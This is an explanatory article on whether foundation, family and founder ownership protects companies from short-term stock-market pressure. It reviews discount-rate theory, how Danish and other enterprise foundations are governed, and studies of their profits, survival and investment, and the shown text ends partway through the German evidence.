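# Foundation, family and founder ownership as protection from short-term pressure

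## What is short-term pressure, and how could ownership shield a company from it?

Short-term pressure is anything that makes managers favour quick results over larger ones that come later. Most large publicly traded companies belong to thousands of people and funds who take no part in running them. These shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive, and any shareholder who dislikes the results can sell on the next trading day. This arrangement lets companies raise money from strangers, but it also gives managers a reason to watch the share price and the next quarter's profit. Many academics, politicians and investors have argued that managers watch them too closely.

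Some companies have owners who can shield managers from stock market pressure. Nonprofit foundations or similar bodies control companies such as the Swiss watchmaker Rolex, the German engineering group Bosch and the Danish shipping group A. P. Møller-Maersk (Schröder and Thomsen 2025, *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*). Families control many more. The founders of Google and Facebook kept control by holding shares with extra votes. Large investors who hold ordinary shares for many years provide a looser form of protection. Ownership is insulated when it prevents dispersed shareholders from replacing managers or forcing a sale of the company. Defenders of insulated ownership expect it to make companies invest more patiently, while critics expect it to make managers complacent.

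### Pressure as a higher discount rate

A hypothetical project costs 10 million today and returns 16 million in five years, with nothing in between. Money that arrives later is worth less than money in hand because the company could have earned a return on it in the meantime. Managers therefore reduce the future sum by a yearly percentage, called the discount rate. At 8% a year, the 16 million is worth 16 ÷ 1.08⁵, or about 10.9 million today, which is more than the project costs, so it is worth doing. At 15%, it is worth only about 8.0 million, so the managers reject the project. The project breaks even at a rate of roughly 9.9%.

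The right discount rate is the cost of capital, which is the return that shareholders and lenders could expect elsewhere at the same risk. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) defines short-termism as the use of discount rates above that cost, so that managers pass up good long-term opportunities. Managers under pressure can act as if the rate were higher even when they use the right one in their calculations. For example, a finance chief may calculate that a project is profitable at 8% but drop it anyway because the outlay would hurt this quarter's profit. A higher rate lowers the value of later payments more. Raising it from 8% to 15% takes about 6% off the present value of a payment due in one year, 27% off a payment due in five, and more than 70% off a payment due in twenty.

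Real companies do use discount rates above their cost of capital. *Sticky Discount Rates*, by Fukui, Gormsen and Huber, quotes the software company Intuit telling analysts in 2014 that its capital cost about 9 or 9.5% and that it required 15% from new projects. At 15%, Intuit would reject the invented project even though the project's return would exceed Intuit's cost of capital. Thomsen and colleagues cite older surveys in which US managers used rates around double the cost of capital. Gormsen and Huber's *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025) used companies' calls with analysts and found a smaller average gap of 3 percentage points. In the United States, the gap widened from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020. Their longer article, *Corporate Discount Rates* (2025), found that a gap one point wider is associated with an investment rate 0.8 points lower over the following year.

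Short-term pressure explains at most part of that gap. Some companies raise the rate to cover head-office costs that their project forecasts leave out. Others left their rates unchanged while interest rates fell. The gap is also wider where competition is weak, since a company with few rivals can turn down decent projects for years without losing its market.

*The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey that asked US finance executives to imagine a project returning 16% at a company whose capital costs 12%. The executives put the average chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still hit the analysts' profit forecast exactly, but at 59% if it would miss the forecast by ten cents a share. The project's return, risk and cost of capital were the same in both cases, which helps isolate the pressure to meet the forecast.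 About 80% of the executives also said they would cut research, advertising or maintenance to reach a profit target, and 55% said they would delay a project even at a small loss of value. This is metric pressure, the push to improve a measured number even when doing so harms what the number stands for. The cases were hypothetical and only about one executive in ten replied, though people seldom volunteer that they would act against their employer's interests.

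Evidence from company accounts is consistent with the survey. In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, Terry (2023) found that research spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at US companies whose profits just met forecasts than at those that just missed. Terry treats this as a sign of manipulation near the target, not an estimate of the effect of meeting it.

It is less clear whether the problem is getting worse. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* reports that investors were paying historically high prices relative to current earnings and that corporate research spending was at a record high, which both count against the idea that it is.

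### The channels

Pressure reaches managers by several routes, and an owner who closes one may leave the next wide open.

The classic source of short-term pressure is the threat of a takeover. If the share price falls, an outside buyer can offer shareholders slightly more than the market price, buy a majority of the shares and replace the management. In the economist Jeremy Stein's models from the late 1980s, managers respond to this threat by cutting investments that outsiders cannot observe, to show higher profits now.

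Shareholders can also act without buying the company. They vote on directors and on proposals at the annual meeting, and activist funds buy modest stakes and then campaign for a sale, a share buyback or a new chief executive. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, moved to scrap its rules on shareholder proposals, according to Beyoud's *SEC moves to scrap rules on shareholder proxy proposals* (2026). Guidance of 2 December lets investment advisers and their clients choose not to vote at all, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026). A separate SEC proposal would let companies report profits twice a year instead of quarterly. In Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), Wharton professors say the regulator overstates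 the benefits and understates the harms.

Managers also feel pressure because of their own pay and careers. Their share options and share awards lose value when the share price falls. Reputation seems to matter more to them than the annual bonus. In a survey by Graham and colleagues, 77% of executives said that hitting targets helped the management team's standing outside the company, while 40% mentioned employees' bonuses. Managers have some reason to worry about missing targets. Terry found that top executives at companies that just met forecasts earned 3.6% more than those at companies that just missed, and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year. The average chance of leaving was about 12%.

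A company that spends more than it earns needs new capital. If it sells shares at a low price, it gives up more of the company for the same money, so managers who expect to raise funds next year care about this year's share price, even if nobody can vote them out. Borrowing also creates pressure, because loan contracts often contain covenants (promises to keep profits or debts within set limits), and a breach can let the lender demand early repayment.

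Competitors can put pressure on a company without having a contract with it. By cutting prices or launching a product first, they can force any company to respond, whoever owns it. Companies also create pressure for themselves through budgets, sales quotas and bonus thresholds. Several finance chiefs told Graham and colleagues that their internal profit target was higher than the analysts' forecast.

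Forty-six of the survey's responses came from companies without listed shares, which gives a rough idea of how executives behave without stock market pressure. Only 39% of these executives said that meeting profit targets helped the share price, against 82% at listed companies. But 70% mentioned avoiding a breach of loan covenants, against 27%, and 63% mentioned bonuses, against 40%. About 86% would cut research, advertising or maintenance to reach a target, against 80% at listed companies. The group is small and this last difference is not statistically significant, but the results don't support the idea that taking a company off the stock market is enough to stop managers from cutting long-term spending to meet profit targets.

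### Four shields

An ordinary share combines control rights, which let the holder vote on or decide company matters, with cash-flow rights, which entitle the holder to a share of the profits. Most shields place the control rights with someone who has little reason to sell, but they differ in what happens to the cash-flow rights.

An enterprise foundation is a self-governing nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in a business. Nobody owns the foundation, so the people who cast its votes have no personal claim on the profits. A controlling family usually keeps a large share of both the votes and the profits, and may hope to pass the company to its children. A founder whose shares carry more votes than other people's can control a company while owning a minor part of its profits. A patient investor has the ordinary rights of any shareholder, and protects the company only while choosing to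 keep the shares.

The table shows how each arrangement affects each channel, assuming that the foundation, family or founder holds a majority of the votes and the patient investor does not.

| Channel | Foundation | Family | Founder with extra votes | Patient investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover threats | Blocks | Blocks, while the family agrees | Blocks | Weakens |
| Shareholder votes and activism | Blocks | Blocks, while the family agrees | Blocks | Weakens |
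| Pay tied to the share price | Depends on the pay terms the owner allows | Depends on the pay terms the owner allows | Depends on the pay terms the owner allows | Leaves open |
| Need for new capital | Leaves open, and can make it worse | Leaves open, and can make it worse | Weakens | Weakens, if the investor will put in more |
| Lenders | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Rivals | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
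| Internal targets | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |

The forms of ownership differ most in how well they protect a company when it needs new capital. A foundation or family that sells many ordinary shares loses its majority, so it may have to choose between growth and control. A founder can have both by selling shares with few or no votes, although buyers still decide what those shares are worth. An owner can also limit pressure from lenders by borrowing little, but no form of ownership ensures this by itself, so the owner has to choose that policy and accept its drawbacks.

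### The opposing prediction

Ownership that prevents impatient shareholders from dismissing a good manager can also protect a bad one. This can lead to agency costs, the losses that arise when those who run a company serve their own interests instead of its owners' interests or its purpose. Schröder and Thomsen explain why, under standard theory, these costs should be high when a foundation owns the company: board members gain nothing personally from higher profits, they often choose their own successors, they face no threat of a takeover, and the company may run short of capital. The foundation's charter also usually forbids it to sell, which is an ordinary shareholder's last resort. Families and founders do have money at stake, which should help, but they too can keep an incompetent relative or an ageing founder in charge.

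A discount rate can also be too low. Suppose another project costs 10 million and returns 14 million in five years. At the proper rate of 8%, that return is worth about 9.5 million today, so the company should reject the project. A manager who faces no pressure and applies 5% values the return at 11.0 million and goes ahead. Thomsen and colleagues acknowledge that rates below the cost of capital lead to overinvestment, but they consider such excessive patience self-defeating because it endangers the company's long-term finances.

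Some pressure may be deliberate. Gormsen and Huber report in *Corporate Discount Rates* that many managers told analysts that a steady, high required return protects investors against empire building, the habit of expanding a company for the sake of running something bigger. Similarly, in Terry's model, managers would overspend on research because they enjoy the prestige, so boards punish them for missing profit targets. This benefits shareholders by raising the value of the average company by about 1%, but it lowers economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year because other companies can't learn from research that never takes place. The 1% gain depends on Terry's assumption that managers lean towards too much research, which may not hold everywhere.

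### How to read the measures

Researchers who test these predictions mostly rely on four measures, and each has a blind spot that matters for patient companies.

Return on assets is a year's profit divided by the value of the company's assets in its accounts. Studies define profit differently, and Schröder and Thomsen use both profit before interest, tax and depreciation and profit before interest and tax. Under US accounting rules, companies deduct research spending from profit at once, as Terry points out, but spread the cost of a factory over years. A company with assets of 100 and a profit of 8 can therefore raise its return for the year from 8% to 10% by cutting 2 from its research budget, so a short-sighted cut can look like better performance.

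Tobin's q is the market value of a company's shares and debt divided by the book value of its assets, though researchers often use the book value of the debt. Because share prices reflect expected profits, q can rise long before a project makes money. It is also higher when a company has valuable patents or brands that its accounts omit, or when it faces little competition. Gormsen and Huber found that the rise in q across the United States came disproportionately from the companies that had raised their required returns furthest above their cost of capital. A company can therefore have a high q while investing too little. Many family and foundation companies have no q because their shares aren't listed.

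Survival, the share of companies that still exist after a given number of years, is an intuitive but imperfect measure of long-term focus. An owner who refuses to sell or close a failing business raises the survival rate, while a merger that ends a company lowers it even if shareholders received an excellent price.

Investment rates compare a company's spending on the future with its size or with the wear on its existing assets. The LessWrong post *short termism* explains that the consultancy McKinsey uses the second comparison in its index of corporate horizons, dividing capital spending by depreciation. That ratio leaves out research spending, where Terry found the clearest cuts; the estimated drop in spending on buildings and equipment was too imprecise to be conclusive. More investment is also not always better, as the project returning 14 million shows.

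The selection effect lies behind all four. It is a difference that exists because certain firms adopted a structure, not because the structure changed them. A founder with a thriving company and no wish to sell is a likely candidate to set up a foundation, and the company may go on thriving for the same reasons as before. Schröder and Thomsen call the founder's decision "clearly non-random" and note that it depends on purpose and company culture, which are hard to measure. Foundation ownership also changes so rarely that researchers can seldom observe the same company both with and without it.

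## How does a foundation own and govern a company?

A founder who sets up an enterprise foundation gives the company away for good. The founder transfers shares to the foundation, writes a charter that fixes its purpose and appoints its first board. The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundation Model Law* (2025), a draft statute that legislators can borrow from, defines a foundation by five features. It is a legal person, its assets are irrevocably separate from the founder's, it has no owners or members, it serves purposes the founder chose, and its board acts in the interest of the foundation and those purposes.

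### From gift to dividend

Because the gift is irrevocable, the founder cannot take the shares back and the founder's children cannot inherit them. Denmark's act on enterprise foundations (Retsinformation, *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*) also bars the founder, the founder's spouse and their close relatives from forming a majority of the board unless the regulator agrees.

Tax explains part of the appeal of foundation ownership. Until 1987, Danish founders who gave shares to a foundation avoided inheritance, wealth and capital gains taxes, according to *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018). But tax and generosity do not explain why founders want the foundation to keep the company. A founder who mainly wanted to fund good causes would have the foundation sell the shares and spread the money over many investments, since a charity that depends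 on one company can lose everything. *The Performance of Foundation-Owned Companies* (Thomsen and Hansmann, 2013) makes this argument and concludes that founders who want the foundation to keep the company care most about the company's survival, and about charity second.

Charters often put the company before charity. The Hempel Foundation, which owns a Danish paint maker, must first secure the company's continuation and development. Once it has done that, it uses its profits to support cultural, scientific and other charitable causes, mainly in shipping, trade and industry.

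The founder appoints the first board, which then usually elects its own new members. However, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which dates from 1876 and controls the brewery. Some charters reserve a seat for a descendant of the founder. Danish employees may elect a third of the members, but Hansmann and Thomsen found that employees did so in only 21% of the foundations studied.

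The foundation's board votes the foundation's shares at the company's annual meeting to choose the company's board, which hires the chief executive. The foundation's board does not run the company from day to day. Some companies issue A shares with full voting rights, which the foundation keeps, and B shares with limited rights, which the public can buy. This lets the foundation hold most of the votes while owning less than half of the company.

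Suppose a foundation owns 60% of a company that earns 100 million, reinvests 60 million and pays out 40 million as dividends. The foundation receives 24 million and the outside shareholders receive 16 million. The foundation's board can give its 24 million to the causes named in the charter, put the money back into the company or buy another business. Danish law does not require the foundation to give any fixed share to charity.

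A foundation, like any nonprofit, may earn as much as it likes, but its board members may not take the profits. Economists call this ban the nondistribution constraint. Board members may receive a fee for their work, which the Danish act limits to what is customary for the job and reasonable given the foundation's finances. In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, foundation directors earned a little over $13,000 a year on average, about a third of what directors of listed companies earned, and one in ten earned nothing. The ban covers only the foundation, so the company's outside shareholders keep their dividends, and its executives can still earn bonuses if the boards above them allow it.

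### Who checks the board

Nobody outside the foundation can vote its directors out, and private citizens generally cannot sue them for bad management. The remaining check is a public supervisor. In Denmark, the Danish Business Authority has supervised all enterprise foundations since 1 December 2014, according to NJORD Law Firm. Under the act, the agency can demand information, order a board to obey the law or its charter, and appoint investigators at the foundation's expense. It can remove a director who has proved unfit or acted disgracefully. If a board fails to fill a seat as the charter requires, the agency fills it.

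Most of this work concerns legality. For example, *Afgørelse Emilie og Peter Lunds Fond arbejdende bestyrelsesformand og inhabilitet* (2024), a ruling on one Danish foundation, applies the rule that a chairman may not do other jobs for the foundation except in special circumstances. The rule is meant to keep power from concentrating in one person. The agency can remove a board that enriches itself, but it cannot overrule a business decision or remove a board for poor profits, even after decades of mediocre results.

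Other countries rely on courts, charity commissions or tax offices. In the United States, state attorneys general can take a charity's trustees to court, but tax law has affected enterprise foundations more. In 1969 Congress generally limited private foundations to owning 20% of a business's voting shares. Enterprise foundations had been common in the country until then, and the rule eliminated nearly all of them. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey is one of the few that remain.

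### Charities, families and trusts

A foundation's purpose determines who has an interest in watching it. Charitable foundations serve the public, and the hospitals or researchers who might receive a grant have little say over the company. Family foundations support the founder's descendants, who have a reason to ask where the profits went. Danish law keeps family foundations from lasting forever by letting a charter give relatives first claim on payments only if they were alive when the founder created the foundation or belong to the first generation born afterwards.

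English-speaking countries mostly achieve the same result through other legal forms, such as the charitable trust, in which trustees hold the shares and must use them for a stated purpose. Charitable trusts own most of the Tata group, India's largest business group. Hansmann and Thomsen regard these trusts as effectively enterprise foundations.

Foundation ownership takes different forms even within Germany. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Foundation Ownership Affects Creditor Governance* (2024) lists both Bosch and the optics maker Zeiss as foundation-owned companies. At Bosch, the charitable foundation owns most of the shares but has no votes, and a separate trust company holds nearly all the voting rights. The people who spend the dividends therefore do not choose the managers. The Carl Zeiss Foundation used to run its business as part of itself. Since 2004 it has held the shares of a separate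 company, which is the usual arrangement today.

### Slack or a credible promise?

The prediction that foundation-owned companies will be wasteful goes back to a 1983 argument by the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen. Supervising managers is tedious and sometimes unpleasant, so whoever does it has to gain from it. A shareholder who owns 30% of a company and uncovers 10 million of waste is 3 million better off. A foundation director gains nothing by uncovering the same waste, and keeps the seat and the managers' goodwill by overlooking it.

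The law professor Henry Hansmann argued in 1980 that a weak profit motive can be useful when customers cannot judge what they are buying. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer developed the idea in 2001. Suppose a nursing home could save 100,000 a year by cutting its night staff without the residents' families noticing. The manager has a conscience and would give up 50,000 to avoid doing this. A manager who owns the home would still make the cut, because the saving is larger than that. In a nonprofit home, the manager cannot keep the money and can at best spend it on comforts such as a larger office. The manager values these at perhaps 30,000, which is too little to justify the cut. Families who understand this have good reason to choose the nonprofit home.

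Now suppose the home could save the same 100,000 by renegotiating its supply contracts, a chore that the manager would give up 50,000 to avoid. The owner would do the work, but the nonprofit manager would not. The nonprofit manager responds less to money in both cases, which protects the residents in the first and wastes money in the second. The two theories describe the same incentive but differ on whether it does more good than harm, which depends on how easily customers can see what they are getting.

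Hansmann's theory is hard to apply to enterprise foundations because buyers can judge beer and container shipping fairly well, so they don't need a nonprofit owner to protect them. Hansmann and Thomsen answer that the foundation's promise is to the founder. After the founder's death, directors who cannot profit from selling or stripping the company have less reason to betray the founder's wishes. The European Law Institute adds that employees and suppliers may trust such a company more. However, its draft is partly advocacy, since Thomsen helped write it and several enterprise foundations helped fund it.

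Most studies have found foundation-owned companies about as profitable as others, even though a promise to a dead founder does nothing to reduce slack. Thomsen and Hansmann consider several explanations. One is that these companies find it hard to raise capital, so they take on only their best projects. This raises their average return even if they miss many other worthwhile projects. Another is that directors work hard to win better jobs later, but this seems unlikely because the average Danish foundation director is 64.

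The explanation they find most promising is that directors come to identify with the founder and behave as "virtual owners". Denmark's savings banks offer some indirect support. A 1988 law let them become listed companies controlled by foundations, so these foundations had no admired entrepreneur for directors to identify with. Of the 17 banks that converted, only six survived to 2009. But the law also required most of each foundation's directors to sit on its bank's board, a poor arrangement for supervision that may instead explain why so few survived.

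### Managerial distance

Hansmann and Thomsen (2013), in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, treat the overlap between the two boards as part of a broader idea they call managerial distance. This is roughly the extent to which the foundation's board stays out of the company's affairs and sees its results clearly from outside. Some foundations have no distance, because the same people sit on both boards and meet in the same offices. Hansmann and Thomsen expected companies to earn more as distance grew, until the foundation's board no longer knew enough to be useful.

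They gave each foundation one point for each of six features.

| Feature | A foundation scores a point if | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Board separation | No more than two people sit on both boards | Directors do not have to judge their own work |
| Outside ownership | Others own some of the company's shares | Minority shareholders complain about poor results |
| Listed shares | Those shares trade on a stock exchange | The market gives a public verdict on the company |
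| Several companies | It owns more than one company | The board can compare them |
| Separate office | Its address differs from the company's | Directors keep some detachment |
| Charitable purpose | Its charter names a general charitable aim | Profits become a means of giving |

The sample covered 113 Danish companies between 2003 and 2008, each with a foundation that held more than half of the votes. An extra point was associated with a return on assets about one percentage point higher, a large difference given the average return of about 5%. Companies where no more than two people sat on both boards earned 6.6% on their assets, compared with 3.8% for the others. The researchers think this gap is too large for board structure alone to have caused it.

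Some overlap between the foundation's board and the company's board seems useful. Returns were highest where one or two members of a typical six-person foundation board also sat on the company's board, and lower where nobody did. But in 58% of cases more than two people sat on both boards, and in 39% the boards overlapped completely.

Distance may work partly by making it easier to replace a weak chief executive. About 6.5% of the companies changed chief executive in a given year, which is low by international standards. In the 2018 version of the study, which covers 110 companies, Hansmann and Thomsen renamed the score the Foundation Governance Index. They found that each extra point multiplied the odds of a change in chief executive by 1.6, and the link appeared to be stronger when profits were poor. However, they could not tell dismissals from ordinary retirements.

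Higher profits could also lead to a higher score, because a profitable company can more easily list its shares, buy other businesses and pay for a separate office. Among 84 foundations scored for 1998, the scores predicted profits in 2003–2008, while profits in 1998 did not predict a higher score later. This makes reverse causation less likely, although one year's profit is a noisy measure of how well a company was doing.

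Two other results weaken the case. When each company was compared only with itself over time, the link shrank and was no longer statistically significant. But foundations hardly changed their structures in those five years, so this test had little chance of finding an effect. The second result is harder to dismiss. In the 2013 study, distance made no significant difference among companies that had no outside shareholders. Having outside shareholders who want a return may therefore matter as much as the distance between the boards.

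Even so, Danish lawmakers dropped the overlap requirement for savings banks in 2011 after seeing early results from this research. Enterprise foundations must now follow a recommendation against majority overlap or explain why they do not. The Danish act also bars a company's managers from choosing members of the foundation board that oversees them.

A stock market listing earns a point even though defenders of foundations praise them for shielding companies from the stock market. Hansmann and Thomsen argue that a board nobody can remove is free to learn from the share price when it is informative and ignore it when it is not. Listed companies in their sample did earn more than the others, but listing had no significant effect of its own once they accounted for the other features.

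## Do foundation-owned companies invest, survive and perform better?

To test whether a company is better off with a foundation than with another owner, researchers compare foundation-owned companies with similar companies owned by families or investors. Comparing foundations with one another can only show which kinds do well. Studies from Denmark and Germany both find that foundation-owned companies borrow less. Their results on profits conflict, though most of the differences are small. There is some evidence that foundation-owned companies invest more, but it is weaker than one would expect from their reputation for patience.

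### Ten years of Danish companies

Denmark has enough enterprise foundations for statistical work, and the state keeps a register of them. Thomsen and colleagues used the register to find 394 companies that foundations controlled in 2003, leaving out financial firms and very small companies, and followed them until 2012. They compared these companies with about 50,000 other Danish companies a year. The average foundation-owned company had 817 employees, while the average Danish company had 38, so the researchers adjusted for size, profit and industry. They also repeated their tests on large companies alone (those with assets of at least 100 million kroner or at least 100 employees, depending on the test) and made a separate comparison with family companies, loosely defined as those in which a family held at least 5% of the shares.

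The table shows how the foundation-owned companies differed from each group after these adjustments.

| Measure | Against all other companies | Against large companies | Against family companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swings in the largest owner's stake | 3.5 points smaller | 2.7 points smaller | 2.6 points smaller |
| Odds of closing or merging into another company | 36% lower | 58% lower | No clear difference |
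| Managers leaving each year, per 100 companies | 7 fewer | 8 fewer | 3 fewer |
| Equity as a share of assets | 11 points higher | 8 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Long-termism index, from 0 to 1 | 0.012 higher | 0.007 higher | 0.010 higher |

Foundations' charters usually forbid them to sell, so their steady stakes are to be expected. The rows on borrowing and managers are more informative because the boards could have chosen differently.

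Equity is the part of a company's funding that belongs to its owners and never has to be repaid. Before any adjustment, it made up 52% of assets at the foundation-owned companies and 42% at the others. Foundation ownership does not block pressure from lenders, so these companies seem to limit it by borrowing less. But a company that avoids debt, and whose owner does not want to sell shares, has to pay for most of its growth out of past profits.

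The data on managers only partly support critics who expect a protected board to tolerate failure. In normal times, foundation-owned companies lost fewer managers than other companies. After a year of losses, they lost about as many as other companies, and about 7 more per 100 companies than family companies. Thomsen and colleagues suggest that a foundation can replace a manager more easily than a family can replace a relative. They could not tell dismissals from resignations, and among large companies the larger rise in departures after losses was not statistically significant.

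The long-termism index comes closest to measuring patience directly. It ranks companies on nine items in three groups. The investment items cover capital spending, the lifespan of assets and whether the accounts report any research costs. The employee items cover hiring, pay rises and job cuts, and the financing items cover cash, other liquid assets and the share of debt that is long-term. Foundation-owned companies scored 0.48 on average and the others 0.46. After adjustment, the gap was about a tenth of the typical spread between companies.

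Nearly all of that small gap comes from financing, where foundation-owned companies scored about 0.04 higher than every comparison group. They did not differ from any group on the employee items. On the investment items, they scored slightly higher than Danish companies in general, about the same as family companies, and lower than other large companies. The index measures research crudely, because it records only whether research costs appear in the accounts, and many unlisted companies do not report them. Still, the Danish results show that foundation-owned companies are patient in how they fund themselves, but there is little sign that they also invest more.

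### Survival and the head start

The raw difference in survival is much larger. Thomsen and colleagues estimated that 30% of foundation-owned companies survive past age 40, compared with 10% of other companies.

Part of this lead arises because a company has to survive for a while before it can get a foundation. A typical founder might set one up some 30 years after starting the company. If the company fails after 12 years, it counts as a failure among ordinary companies, even if the founder had always meant to give it to a foundation.

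The researchers acknowledge the problem and compare survival among older companies. Of the companies that reached 30, 80% of the ordinary ones had disappeared by age 60, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. Starting the count at 30 removes much of the foundation-owned companies' head start but not all of it, because a company that came under foundation ownership at 50 must already have survived to that age.

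The survival estimates also don't adjust for size, and large companies close less often than small ones. In the yearly test of closures in the table, which does adjust for size, foundation-owned companies still closed less often than Danish companies in general, but the researchers found no reliable difference from family companies. Both tests also count a merger as a closure, so some of the extra survival reflects charters that forbid a sale.

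### Profits at listed companies

Schröder and Thomsen tested whether such caution costs companies money, using 4,466 yearly observations of 296 listed companies from around the world between 2001 and 2020. In 97 of the companies, a foundation was the largest owner and held at least 20% of the votes. They matched these with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries.

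The foundation-owned companies had an average return on assets of 12.1%, against 10.0% for the others. The gap was 2.4 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for industry and year, and 2.8 points after they also adjusted for features such as size, debt and age. The foundation-owned companies' Tobin's q was about 0.5 higher after the same adjustments, a large difference given the whole-sample average of 1.4.

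Both gaps shrink on closer inspection. The main profit figure does not deduct depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and machines. Suppose two companies each have assets of 100. One earns 12 before depreciation of 6, and the other earns 10 before depreciation of 4. The first looks two points more profitable, but both earn 6 after depreciation. When Schröder and Thomsen deducted depreciation, the advantage of foundation-owned companies fell to between 0.3 and 0.6 points. Companies that invest heavily in equipment have large depreciation charges, which may explain some of the fall.

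A minority of highly valued companies accounts for much of the gap in Tobin's q, and the median difference was only about 0.07. The advantage was about 1.4 in health care, medical equipment and drugs, compared with just under 0.4 in other industries. The researchers see this as support for the theory that a nonprofit owner reassures customers who cannot judge what they are buying. But a few very successful foundation-owned drug companies would produce the same pattern, whatever their customers thought of foundations.

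The two groups of companies also come largely from different countries. The United States and Japan supply almost half of the observations in the comparison group but under 4% of those on foundation-owned companies. Denmark, India, Austria, Sweden and Germany supply most of the rest. The main estimates adjust for economic growth and for whether a country has an English-style legal system, but not for other differences between countries. If Japanese companies earn less than Danish ones for reasons unrelated to ownership, that difference would wrongly count as an effect of foundation ownership. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only countries that had both kinds of company, the gap in Tobin's q remained. The gap in profit after depreciation fell from 0.7 points to 0.3 points, and was no longer statistically significant, once they adjusted for company features.

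These weaknesses count more against the claim that foundation ownership raises profits than against the claim that it does no harm. Standard theory predicts that directors with no stake in the profits will let costs rise and returns fall, but none of the main estimates supports this. The foundation-owned companies also had higher sales per unit of assets and paid out a larger share of their profits as dividends. One result fits the theory, though it is only weakly significant. The profit advantage shrank as companies held more cash and disappeared once cash reached roughly 23% of assets, as one would expect if managers grow careless with idle money.

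### Investment, and the cost of a listing

The same study offers the best evidence that foundation-owned companies invest more. Each year they spent more on buildings and equipment than comparable companies did, by about 1% of their assets. With research spending included, the difference was 1.3 to 1.5%. These figures suggest that most of the extra money went into physical assets, but subtracting one from the other is risky because the second excludes companies that do not report their research spending. Terry found the clearest signs of cuts under pressure in research, so the extra investment addresses short-termism less directly than the totals imply.

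Schröder and Thomsen also compared foundation-owned companies with each other, using a wider sample of 369 that included unlisted ones. Among companies matched on size and industry, listed ones earned 3.4 to 4.9 percentage points less on their assets than unlisted ones. Their fixed assets also grew more slowly, by an amount equal to 3.2% of total assets a year. These differences are larger than those between foundation-owned companies and other companies. They are also more trustworthy in one respect, because this comparison adjusts for country and the other does not.

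The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought outside shareholders kept managers alert. They suggest instead that shareholders who want quick profits weaken a foundation's long-term commitment even when they cannot outvote it. This would fit the survey evidence that managers worry about their reputation and the value of their own shares as well as about dismissal. If the researchers are right, voting control removes only some of the pressure, and staying off the stock market removes more.

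Another explanation is that low profits lead companies to list, rather than listing leading to low profits. Companies often list because they need money, and a very profitable company can pay for its own investments and has less reason to bring in outside investors. The researchers found that differences in age did not explain the gap, but they could not match companies on profitability before the decision to list. Their measure of growth in fixed assets also leaves out research, which may matter more at the listed companies.

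Hansmann and Thomsen found no such disadvantage in Denmark, and two German studies, described below, find either no difference or a benefit from combining a foundation with a listing. The international result therefore gives serious reason to think that short-term pressure can affect a company even when a foundation controls it, but the size of the effect is not yet settled.

### A crisis, a takeover and the accounts

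Differences in average profits may reflect hidden differences between companies, so Schröder and Thomsen looked for times when the owner should matter most. One was the financial crisis of 2008, which hit companies suddenly while their ownership stayed the same. In 2009 and 2010, the Tobin's q of foundation-owned companies rose by almost 0.4 relative to that of similar companies. The estimate fell to 0.17 and was only marginally significant when the researchers compared each company only with its own past. Investors seem to have considered these companies safer in a crisis. This could be because a foundation owned them, or because the companies that founders give to foundations are more resilient to begin with.

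The researchers also report that foundation-owned companies kept more of their employees during the crisis. This result is based on 197 observations and is only marginally significant. The estimate implies that these companies' workforces roughly doubled relative to those of other companies within a few years, which is not believable. Foundation-owned companies may have kept more of their employees, but the estimate is not a reliable measure of how many jobs a foundation saves.

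The opposite worry is that managers whom nobody can remove will buy other companies to build an empire. If investors think a buyer is overpaying, its share price usually drops when it announces the deal. To test the worry, the researchers measured how far each buyer's shares beat the US stock market around 196 acquisition announcements. Over seven days, foundation-owned buyers beat the market by 1.2% and other buyers by 0.9%. After the researchers adjusted for the country, the target's industry and features of the deal, the gap was 4.5 percentage points.

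An adjustment that turns a gap of 0.3 points into one of 4.5 deserves suspicion, especially with so few deals spread over so many countries and industries. Using an American index for companies listed in Copenhagen or Mumbai also adds noise. But the test does show that investors did not react worse when a foundation owned the buyer. Schröder and Thomsen think the likely explanation is that foundation-owned companies are cautious. Paying for a deal with new shares could dilute the foundation's control, and paying in cash would reduce the company's financial flexibility, so these companies probably go ahead only when a deal's benefits clearly outweigh those drawbacks.

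Reported profits can hint at how much pressure managers feel to hit targets. Part of any year's profit has not yet arrived as cash and depends on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will pay their bills. Researchers predict the normal size of this part from sales and equipment, and treat an unusually large deviation as a sign that managers are adjusting the figures. Foundation-owned companies deviated less, which fits the idea that their managers feel less need to hit a target. But the difference was only 0.1 to 0.2% of assets, so they appear to face much the same temptations as other managers.

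One might also expect an owner with a public purpose to care about more than profit. Schröder and Thomsen report that, in their companion study on sustainability, foundation-owned companies performed better environmentally and socially. They counted a company as foundation-owned if a foundation held a stake of at least 10%, so the foundation may have had little influence over some of these companies.

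### A less flattering picture from Germany

Germany also has many enterprise foundations, but the evidence on profits there leans the other way. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, compared 164 foundation-owned companies with 757 others of similar size in the same industries between 2003 and 2012. Most of the companies in both groups were unlisted, and most of the comparison companies belonged to families or a few other owners. The comparison is demanding because many of those owners are patient too.

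The typical foundation-owned company earned 6.7% on its assets after depreciation, and the typical comparison company earned 7.5%. Foundation-owned companies had steadier profits, with yearly swings of 3.7 percentage points compared with 4.8. Riskier companies tend to earn more, so the lower risk of foundation-owned companies may be enough to explain their lower return.

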